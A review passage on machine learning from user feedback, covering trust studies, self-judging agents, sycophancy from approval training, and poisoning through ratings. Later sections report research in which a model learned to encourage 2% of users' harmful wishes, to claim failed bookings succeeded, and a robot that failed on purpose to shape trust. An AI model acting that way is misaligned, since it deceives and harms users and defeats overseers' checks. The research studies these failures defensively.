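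With several teachers, a program can give more weight to the reliable ones. Suppose Ana's verdicts are right 90% of the time and Ben's 60%. Ana calls a robot's grip good and Ben calls it bad. If good and bad were equally likely beforehand, and the two make mistakes independently,

odds that the grip was good = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 6

or a probability of 86%. Counting votes would give a tie. Ben's opinion still counts for something, since Ana's verdict alone would have given 90%.

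The program first has to find out how reliable they are. It can do so without knowing any right answers, provided there are at least three teachers. For two teachers who each choose between two answers,

2 × rate of agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

where a and b are their chances of being right. If Ana and Ben agree on 58% of grips, the left side is 0.16. That fits 90% and 60%, but it also fits 60% and 90%, or 70% each. Now add Cleo, who agrees with Ana 74% of the time and with Ben 56%. Those figures give 0.48 and 0.12, so

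(2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.48 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64

and Ana is right 90% of the time. The same sum gives 60% for Ben and 80% for Cleo, assuming that each of them is right more often than not.

This weighting fails when two teachers share a mistake, because the program treats their agreement as evidence that both are reliable. It also assumes there is one right answer. If Ben likes a firm grip because he has arthritis and drops things, the calculation will treat his preference as an error. For matters of taste, separate models for each user work better than a weighted average.

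### Do people get better with practice?

Some people clearly get better at teaching a system as they use it. The Wekinator is a program that lets musicians make new instruments by pairing gestures with sounds, so that moving an arm in front of a camera changes the music. Amershi and colleagues describe a course in which students who used it learned to spot noise in their own training examples and to give clearer ones. Some also changed their goals to suit what the system could do. Changing goals is harmless if a musician ends up with a different instrument from the one they planned. It would be more worrying if a patient gave up on teaching a robot to help them dress and settled for whatever it learned easily.

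The Wekinator lets people immediately hear the result of every change, and the students had a reason to continue. With other systems, it is hard to get people back for a second lesson. In *Train your robot in AR* (2025), from Honda's research institute in Europe, office workers could put on a headset whenever they liked and teach a virtual robot to use a microwave or toaster. After each demonstration, the robot summed up what it had learned and asked about similar cases, such as whether a microwave could also heat cola. People found it engaging, but few returned, and their teaching did not change significantly between the first and second sessions.

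People may give a system less input because they are tired of it or because they have become better at using it. *PAIR* (2026) followed people for two weeks as they talked to an agent that responds to their emotions. They used it about as often throughout, but their messages got 4.3% shorter each day, or over 40% shorter by the end. They also came to rate it slightly more helpful. One participant had learned to open with as few words as possible while keeping the context. Another had begun to share less because the advice was repetitive. A system could not distinguish these two cases from message length alone.

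The best evidence on the effects of practice comes from conversation logs, which also supply the replies used to train language models. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Copilot users over six months in 2024, comparing the first quarter of each person's active days with the last. People's messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and the share of completed tasks rose by 0–2%. The differences between occasional and frequent users were about ten times larger and existed from the start. Copilot's users as a group moved towards more complex tasks, mainly because new users arrived with different habits.

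Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found similar habits among 7,955 users of a different chatbot service. They separated what people asked for from how they phrased it. Their fitted curves for regular users show about 4 kinds of request and 2 ways of asking after 5 conversations, and about 14 kinds of request but only 3 or 4 ways of asking after 20. People who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. People who are already polite would write "please" both early and late, and Zhu and colleagues do not claim that early use causes later use.

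Anthropic (2026) seems to have found the opposite, that long-standing users of its model Claude are more likely to get a successful response. The Decoder puts the gap at roughly 4 percentage points after controlling for task type, model, use and country. But comparing long-standing users with new ones can show a gap even if no one improves, because less successful users may quit. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed 60% of the time and half succeed 70% of the time, for an average of 65%. If nine in ten of the less successful half quit, the average among those who remain is 69%. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided this problem by following the same people over time, so their result deserves more weight.

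People may still learn to correct an assistant. Hicke and Tomlinson's measures are coarse, and Zhu and colleagues looked only at the first message of each conversation, before any corrections.

### What designers can do

The strongest result comes from minigolf, where people who had several ways to respond got about five times as many hits. Thomaz and Breazeal's separate channel for guidance also suggests that having more than one way to respond helps. But offering more controls is not enough if their effects are unclear, as with the guide button.

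There is also good evidence for letting the learner ask questions, but it is less clear when it should ask them. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether Simon asked constantly, occasionally, or only when invited. Given a choice between the last two, two-thirds of the teachers preferred to invite the questions. Yet teachers answered a larger share of the questions when Simon asked constantly, which was the reverse of what Cakmak and colleagues had expected. Part of the explanation is that Simon could ask for only one piece to be changed at a time, so it sometimes had to ask a pointless question, one that gave it no new information, before it could ask a useful one. When it asked only occasionally, most of the questions that people declined were pointless ones. Because people notice such questions, a robot should avoid asking them.

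The kind of question a robot asks also matters. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz distinguish requests for a label, requests for a demonstration and questions about a feature, such as whether the robot should keep its hand at the same angle. According to *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), people thought the robot smartest when it asked about features. This finding is about impressions, but feature questions also have a practical advantage. Simon could ask whether the colour of the square matters, and the teacher could answer without moving any paper.

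The log studies suggest giving chatbot users advice early. Zhu and colleagues found one event, the switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, that got people experimenting again, so a new version may be another good time to show users how to give better instructions. Hicke and Tomlinson also recommend prompting people to break their habits, but neither study tested whether this works. The simplest improvement to Simon may be a signal that it has finished learning and the teacher can stop, but Cakmak and colleagues did not test this.

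## How giving feedback changes trust in the system

People who taught the robot Simon overestimated it when it asked no questions and underestimated it when it did. Outside an experiment, such misjudgments affect how much people rely on a system. Trust calibration is the process of reaching appropriate trust, where people rely on a system only as far as its performance justifies.

Suppose a nature app identifies 90% of trees correctly but only 50% of mushrooms, and a walker with a field guide gets 75% of each right. If she looks up equal numbers of trees and mushrooms, she will be right 70% of the time if she always believes the app, 75% if she never uses it, and 82.5% if she uses the app for trees and the guide for mushrooms. Believing the app about mushrooms is over-reliance, and ignoring it about trees is unwarranted rejection. Rejection can also be dangerous. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan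 (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, cite a case in which train operators switched off automatic alarms they distrusted, and accidents increased.

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. People's answers don't always match how much they rely on the system in practice.

### People like to have a say

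Research on fair procedure suggests that giving feedback should increase trust. As Honeycutt and colleagues recount, Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza found in 1995 that team members trusted their leader more, and had more confidence in the decision, when the leader had actively considered their views. A 1996 study by van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke found a similar effect for decision procedures. But in both studies, people who gave their views and were ignored lost trust.

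People also seem to want a say over software. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found earlier that people abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than a person. In the first study of their *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. They had nine facts about each student and earned up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

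When people had to accept all the model's forecasts or none, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% chose it.

A second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. When people could not adjust the model, 47% chose it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5 and 68% by up to 2. An adjustment of two percentiles can only slightly reduce an average error of 17.5, so people can't have chosen the model because they expected to fix it. They seem to have wanted some control but not to have cared much about the amount.

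The third study checked whether the preference lasts once people have seen their results. After one round of forecasts, 818 people learned how they had done and chose a method for the next round. Over 80% in every group chose to use the model in some way. The average errors in the second round were:

- 24.5 percentiles for people who used only their own judgment
- 20.3 for those who adjusted the model as much as they liked
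- 18.2 for those who used the model alone
- 17.9 for those who could adjust it by up to 10.

Limited control therefore brought people's reliance on the model closer to what its accuracy justified. But it would probably make people more willing to use a bad model too, since being able to adjust a forecast gives them no new information about its accuracy. In a supplementary study, the option to adjust forecasts also made people more willing to use another person's forecasts, by about as much as it did for the algorithm's.

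The model in these studies did not learn from the adjustments. People who change a forecast control that result, whereas people who teach a system can only hope that its later results will be better.

### People who look for errors remember them

Teaching also means looking for errors and spending time on each one, which could make errors seem more common than they are. Honeycutt and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 153 online workers, who reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs. The researchers said a program had drawn boxes around the human faces, but they had made the boxes by hand. All participants judged whether the boxes in each photograph were right. About half also had to correct mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and were told that the program would learn from these corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause after each round made this more believable.

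The program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. All participants saw 18 errors in 90 photographs. They estimated the accuracy after each round, and at the end rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that the system performs reliably, that its output is as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow what it does.

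People who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate. Making corrections accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers about trust (effect size 0.049) and 3.5% for perceived accuracy (0.035). There was no sign that the loss of trust was smaller when the program improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the errors because fixing them took work, while a correct photograph needed only a click. The extra work may also have annoyed people.

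### Three further experiments

The people who made corrections in the 2020 study differed from the others in both doing more work and believing that the program was learning from them. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the effect of the work from that of the belief, and then tried a different task. The programs were again 80% accurate throughout and never learned anything.

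| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 computing students |
| Task | Check boxes around faces, in 3 rounds of 30 photographs | Check the topic of a text and the words behind it, in 3 rounds of 15 texts | As in Experiment 2, with the order of the rounds varied |
| Effect of more detailed feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.43) | Not significant (p = 0.23) |
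| Effect on perceived accuracy | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant (p = 0.39) | Not significant (p = 0.42) |
| Change in perceived accuracy over the rounds | Down (effect size 0.022) | Up (0.166) | Up (0.045) |

In Experiment 1, some people corrected the boxes and others only judged whether they were right. Within each group, the researchers told some that the program would learn from their answers and others that the answers would go to the researchers. What they were told made no significant difference to trust, perceived accuracy or perceived change. But this was a weak test of whether believing that the program is learning affects trust, because those who were told it was learning gave an average rating of only 4.71 out of 7, where 4 was neutral, for whether it used their feedback correctly.

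The results of Experiment 1 are weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that correcting boxes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. Trust did not differ significantly, and the difference in perceived accuracy fell just short of significance. The only significant effect was that people who made corrections were more likely to think the program had got worse (effect size 0.037). Experiment 1 also reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups, so it is not an independent replication. It does not refute the 2020 result either, because an experiment of this size would find a significant effect on trust only about two times in three, even if the effect were as large as in 2020. The evidence that correcting boxes lowers trust therefore comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

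In Experiments 2 and 3, a program decided whether passages came from a computer science or a history textbook, and highlighted the five words that had counted most in its decision. The researchers had reversed its treatment of three words, so that "hardware", for example, counted as evidence for history. One group was told that its answers would go only to the researchers. Another group corrected the topic and rated the words, believing that the program would learn from this. The third group also replaced the words with better ones and put them in order. Trust and perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

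Perceived accuracy rose strongly over the rounds in Experiment 2. The later texts might have happened to make the program look better, so Experiment 3 varied the order of the texts. The rise in Experiment 3 was smaller but still significant.

### Does it matter whether there is one right answer?

Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference between the tasks is how subjective they are. A face is either in the box or not, so someone who corrects a box is fixing a faulty program's mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a text is about history, so choosing them may feel more like adjusting the program to match one's own judgment.

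The idea is plausible, but Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't isolate it. Only the text program showed reasons for its answers. People reviewing photographs also had to do extra work only when the program made an error, whereas people choosing words could improve the list even when the program had classified a text correctly. If effort makes errors more memorable, this difference could explain the results even if subjectivity played no part.

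Perceived accuracy fell in one task and rose in the other whichever kind of feedback people gave, so feedback can't explain the difference. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes wore down people's trust in the photograph task, while people in the text task gradually came to accept the program's reasoning. If so, the text task shows a risk of over-reliance, because people became more confident in a program that was still wrong one time in five.

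*No Explainability without Accountability*, by Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, provides the best evidence against the subjectivity explanation. It reports two experiments, each with about 180 people, using a program that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. Participants gave the program no feedback, corrected its labels, or named the three words that should have counted most in each email. In the first experiment, the program got 5 of 20 emails wrong. Correcting labels, which have one right answer, raised trust compared with giving no feedback. Choosing words also raised trust, but it lowered perceived accuracy. If subjectivity were the main factor, correcting labels should have done more harm than choosing words.

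With a better program that got only 2 of 20 emails wrong, feedback had no clear effect on trust overall. However, people who had to supply words without seeing the program's reasons trusted it less than people who neither supplied words nor saw its reasons.

Differences in the questions people answered may explain some of the conflict. Smith-Renner and colleagues told people that their feedback would take effect at the end of the 20 emails, then asked whether they would trust the program to sort their boss's emails. Someone could therefore think poorly of the current version and still trust the next. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system "performs reliably", which refers to the version people had just spent three rounds checking. An experiment that asked both questions could easily test this explanation.

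### When feedback seems to disappear

Many people expect a system to learn even if they haven't taught it. In their first experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues showed participants an email that the program had mislabeled earlier and asked how it would label the email now. Of those who had given feedback, 82% expected the correct label, as did 53% of those who had given none. Only 13% of the no-feedback group explained that the program had nothing to learn from. An assistant that repeats a mistake is therefore likely to disappoint people even if they never corrected it.

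The disappointment is worse when people have made an effort. According to Honeycutt and colleagues, earlier studies found that people who could not see what their feedback had changed became frustrated and didn't know what to do next. Some were more frustrated than they would have been with no way to give feedback at all. In *Digging into user control* (2020), 100 people each used one of three programs that grouped documents by topic. They most disliked slow updates, followed by changes that did not follow their instructions. They were divided about unexpected changes elsewhere, and some liked these changes when they brought up something interesting.

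A system can also forget what it was taught. Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, in *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust*, had 60 people each teach a mobile robot to recognise objects over five sessions. The robot used one of three learning methods, and trust fell significantly over the sessions if it forgot objects from earlier ones. They did not rate the teaching as any more work, so the loss of trust probably came from the forgetting itself.

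Teaching a system can help people trust it when they see it improve. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) randomly assigned people to teach or supervise a virtual robot that was learning how to behave in a healthcare setting. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to almost none. The teachers' trust held up better than the supervisors' during the early mistakes, and the teachers had more trust in the robot's performance on further tasks. They also took more credit for its improvement, although the experimenters controlled the robot.

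However, in the 2020 photograph experiment, seeing the program improve did not protect people's trust in it. Among people who made corrections, those who saw accuracy rise were more convinced that the program was using their input than those who saw accuracy stay constant, but they did not trust the program significantly more. One possible reason is that the improved program still got one photograph in ten obviously wrong, while the robot ended up nearly flawless.

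### Showing what has changed

If people can't see the effect of their feedback, the system can show it to them. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that telling teachers what a robot has learned can increase their trust and help them concentrate on what it still gets wrong. In a study of teachable robots, Tarakli (2026) found that people who were more deeply involved in the teaching felt more invested in it, but their opinion of the robot depended strongly on its transparency and behaviour.

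It is better to test whether people's reliance on a system changes with its performance than to aim for more trust, which the system may not deserve. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways reliance can fail to adjust. Suppose a program improves from 70% to 90% accuracy. Its user may still believe it is 70% accurate, may raise the estimate only to 75%, or may raise it to 90% and still redo every answer by hand.

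These failures need different remedies. For users whose estimates barely change, the paper suggests trying summaries of the system's performance over time. A note that the system got 27 of the last 30 photographs right might also keep a person from remembering mainly the three corrections. A user who already knows how accurate the system is but still redoes everything needs help deciding which answers to check.

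### Trust affects what the system learns

People who trust a system too much stop checking its answers, so they stop correcting them. If the software treats every answer they keep as a success, it also learns from the mistakes they miss. When a programming assistant makes 100 suggestions and 10 are faulty, a programmer who checks them all rejects those 10. One who checks half rejects about 5 and accepts the other faulty ones, which the assistant then treats as good examples.

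People who trust a system too little may stop using it, and then it learns nothing from them. Their leaving can also make a shared system look better than it is. Suppose half of an assistant's users work in a common programming language, where 10% of its suggestions are bad, and half in a rare one, where 40% are. If everyone uses it equally, 25% of all suggestions are bad. If the second group stops using it, the figure drops to 10% even though the model has not improved, and the company no longer gets the corrections it would need to improve suggestions in the rare language.

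Trust can also influence the kind of feedback people give. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, report that people switch between telling a robot what to do and judging what it did. Their choice depends on how the robot has just performed, how much progress it has made overall and how much they trust it. Two equally capable robots could therefore receive different training data if one performed badly at first.

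Designers can try to manage trust directly, but this is risky when the robot also learns from people's corrections. The robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) chose its actions partly for their effect on a person's trust, and sometimes failed on purpose to improve the team's long-term performance. If a robot that learns from takeovers did this, its training data would include people's corrections of its deliberate mistakes. Telling people which situations the robot handles badly could keep them alert without that side effect.

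## When the system learns the wrong lesson from its users

When an agent fails more often than it succeeds, mistaking even a small share of its failures for successes does a lot of damage to what it learns. Suppose an agent succeeds at 30 of 100 tasks and learns from the ones after which software detects approval in the user's reaction. If the software detects approval after 60% of the successes and 3% of the failures, the agent learns from 18 successes and about 2 failures, so about 10% of its examples are failures. If the software detects approval after 20% of the failures instead, the agent learns from 14 failures, which make up about 44% of its examples.

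The problem can then make itself worse. If those lessons cut the agent's success rate to 10%, the same software accepts 6 successes and 18 failures, so 75% of the next lessons are failures.

### Who should choose the lessons?

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested how this develops over weeks and months. A small language model did 30 tasks a day, and each night a program trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. There were 127 runs, the longest lasting a year. In most of them, the model bought things for a simulated user in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

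The first experiment compared four judges and a model that never trained. The models initially scored about 13 out of 100 on a fixed set of test tasks.

| Who chose the lessons | What the choice depended on | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own check | The true outcome | 63.2 |
| A fixed rule | The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
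| The model itself | The same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody | No training | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves improved quickly at first. After a week, they averaged 55 if they did not see the user's words and 45 if they did, but by day 14 every one had fallen below its day-7 score. In five year-long runs, models that judged themselves and saw the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5 on average, with three at 0. A model trained on true outcomes scored 61 after a year.

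These scores mostly measure one simple skill, completing a purchase. Before training, the model bought something in 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of lessons chosen by true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. The models that collapsed had mostly stopped buying anything. Models might not gain or lose a subtler skill so quickly.

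### When politeness looks like success

Kongsilp next had a second small model do the judging, reading only the request and the user's reaction. Its weights stayed fixed, so the shopping model could not influence how it was judged. The first version did fairly well with a user who reacted plainly to each outcome, though its lead over self-judging was not statistically significant.

Then Kongsilp made the simulated users behave more like people. They sometimes gave vague replies, moved on without comment, or gave up politely. One shopper who wanted loafers got nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The second version of the reaction reader gave this message its top score, so the system learned from the failed attempt. In three of the five runs with this version, the system learned from one to three such conversations on the first night. Its score fell to between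 0 and 3 points the next day and never recovered. In the other two runs, it reached 55 and 57.

The third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of its five runs were at 53–60 on day 14, while the fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

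That comparison makes the third version look somewhat better than it is, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the loafers reply.

### Thanks for work the customer could not check

Even a system that interprets users' reactions perfectly can't learn from them what the users don't know. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test, the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the simulated customer never sees, so the customer may sincerely thank an agent that has used the wrong payment method. The third version interpreted these thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures.

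Over 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the larger of Kongsilp's two models went from completing 23% of test tasks to completing 4%. When it learned from true outcomes instead, it fell to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% is not significant, and there was no untrained model for comparison. The 80% figure is firmer because it does not depend on what the training did afterwards.

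Kongsilp therefore recommends trusting a verdict only when the user can check the result.

### How much do failed lessons explain?

Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, runs with a larger share of failed lessons tended to have lower final scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81. A value of −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Excluding the runs that learned from true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61.

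Part of this is circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures for the judge to accept. The first night gives a cleaner comparison, since all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reaction reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 0–3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything. There are few lessons early on, so one failure can make up most of the first night's training.

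All the users were simulated, and the models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants. A larger model may judge its own work better. After a rejected attempt in the shop, the model could retry under every judge except the true outcome, and successful retries added a second kind of training. Some of the decline under self-judging could come from this difference.

### Forgetting

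Correct lessons can also do harm. The agents that learned from true outcomes in τ²-bench trained only on successes, yet got worse overall. They practised airline and retail tasks, but about three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where they succeeded more often. The larger model's airline score rose from 28% to 35%. Its retail score fell from 11% to 6%, a change within the noise, and its score on telecom, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Telecom scores fell in all six runs across both model sizes.

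Forgetting happens because a neural network uses the same weights for many skills. Suppose airline tasks go best when a certain weight is 1 and retail tasks when it is 0, and the error on each task is the squared distance from its best value. Training that minimises the total error sets the weight to the share of lessons that come from airline tasks:

| Airline share of lessons | Weight | Airline error | Retail error |
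|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Nothing in an airline lesson is wrong. Retail suffers because too few lessons pull the weight back.

Replay, the standard remedy, mixes old examples into each round of training. It works best if the old examples cover all the skills that matter. Kongsilp's program replayed only the most recent lessons, so it reproduced the imbalance towards airline tasks. Replay also preserves bad lessons. The model that collapsed under the third reaction reader stayed at 0 for all 60 days while it kept replaying them. Replay also requires a company to store its users' conversations if it wants to train on them again.

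Another approach limits how much the weights can change. Some methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Others use adapters such as LoRA, which forget less than full fine-tuning but also learn less, according to research that Kongsilp cites. An adapter can still override a skill while switched on, and it can forget its own earlier lessons. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs with the self-judging model, including one that froze the old adapter and added a new one every two days. Protecting old lessons doesn't stop the judge from accepting bad new ones, and the four designs' average scores fell from 46–53 on day 7 to 26–38 by day 14.

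Having too few lessons may cause a different kind of decline. The four models that did well under the third reaction reader fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 9–22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They got about two lessons a day, while models that learned from true outcomes got about twenty. The replay store held 40–50 lessons, so replacing its contents took about three weeks instead of two days. Perhaps the models trained on the same few purchases so often that they learned details that did not apply to other products. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests testing it by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

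### Why training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. The software may correctly register that a user likes an answer, but people sometimes like being told they are right when they are wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this worse. In the idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback,

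new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how hard the training pushes for reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting. With β at 1, it will agree 40% of the time after training, and with β at 2, 65%. If correcting earns the extra point instead, training with β at 2 cuts agreement to 3%. A model that is already sure of its facts has less to lose. If it agreed only 0.1% of the time to begin with, the higher β would raise that to just 0.7%.

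The effect of training on approval therefore depends on whether agreeing with the user or correcting them scores higher. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge, and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. For 30–40% of the questions, agreement scored higher on average. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common, and the increase was larger when there were more answers to pick from. On the rest, it made agreement less common. So training on approval can make a model more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

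In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found only a modest preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human judgments. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right and agreeing was therefore correct.

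There were exceptions. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries judged answers for a study of diverse values. The gap seems to depend heavily on who judges the answers and what they are asked to do. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake. They did not test this, but the same person does both in every system that learns from its own users.

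### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

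In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If ratings count half as much as the main signal, the honest answer scores 0.25 points higher overall. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher, although neither signal has changed.

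That account was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data. The episode is therefore good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it does not show that ratings alone caused it.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. A small group of users tried the new version before release and seemed to like it, as one would expect with a flattering model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went by the positive results.

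Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 20%. Applying the penalty requires a detector that identifies when the user is wrong and when the answer endorses the mistake, and training would push the model to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically but did not test it themselves.

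Replacing users with an automated judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking guides for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One guide rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. A small model trained on guides that emphasised these values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when it was trained on guides that emphasised the opposite. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked the values because they expected them to encourage agreement. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions.

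### Learning whom to manipulate

A model that can tell its users apart may learn to flatter only those who reward flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful wishes, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but 2% gave them when the chatbot encouraged the wish. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else sound advice.

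A group this small can shape the model's behaviour because the model can target it without losing points with other users. Suppose harmful encouragement gains one point with each of two users in 100 and loses one point with each of the other 98. Encouraging everyone changes the average score by −0.96, but encouraging only those two raises it by 0.02. Training pushes the model towards even small improvements like this one.

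In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, but users could not see the failure. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Kongsilp's customer-service runs showed the same weakness, and both cases resemble how Cursor's coding agent exploited gaps in its reward.

The remedies only partly worked. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding standard safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, left the therapy chatbot almost as harmful but improved its results on safety tests. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even in the most harmful models, and they did not detect the chatbot that targeted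 2% of users.

The vulnerable users were simulated, and most of their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also appeared without that description. Nobody knows what share of real users would reward harmful advice, or how easily a model could recognise them. But since the targeting appeared even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, averaging over all users is a poor way to look for it.

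### Remembering only the user's side

An assistant can also become more sycophantic without any training, because of the notes it keeps. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, and later asked the assistant a related question. They counted how often a model that would otherwise have answered correctly switched to the user's mistake.

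On moral questions with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation. With notes from three commercial memory systems instead, it switched 18.1% to 41.2% of the time. On scientific and medical questions, the rates were much lower, rising from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

The problem seems to come from the notes, which often record what the user believed but leave out the assistant's objection. Mem0 had the highest rate, which was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's moral view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation as well, or a summary of the whole exchange, reduced the problem. The notes influenced the model just as strongly when the user was right, and led it to answer correctly 72–87% of the moral questions it would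 otherwise have got wrong.

A profile of the user can have a similar effect. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile just before the question raised the rate of wrongful agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the extra text itself did not cause the increase. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no increase from memory profiles in Llama 4 Scout, and none from information about the user in GPT-5.1.

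### Teaching it badly on purpose

Some users mislead a system deliberately. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day of its release, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of the messages only repeated what users had told Tay to say, so it is hard to know how much it had learned.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could make lasting changes to a model for everyone, just by asking questions and rating the answers. When 10% of 2,000 training examples came from such a user, the model picked a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before.

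The number of bad ratings mattered more than their share, so a popular product can't rely on its many honest ratings to outweigh them. A hundred bad ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the bad ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

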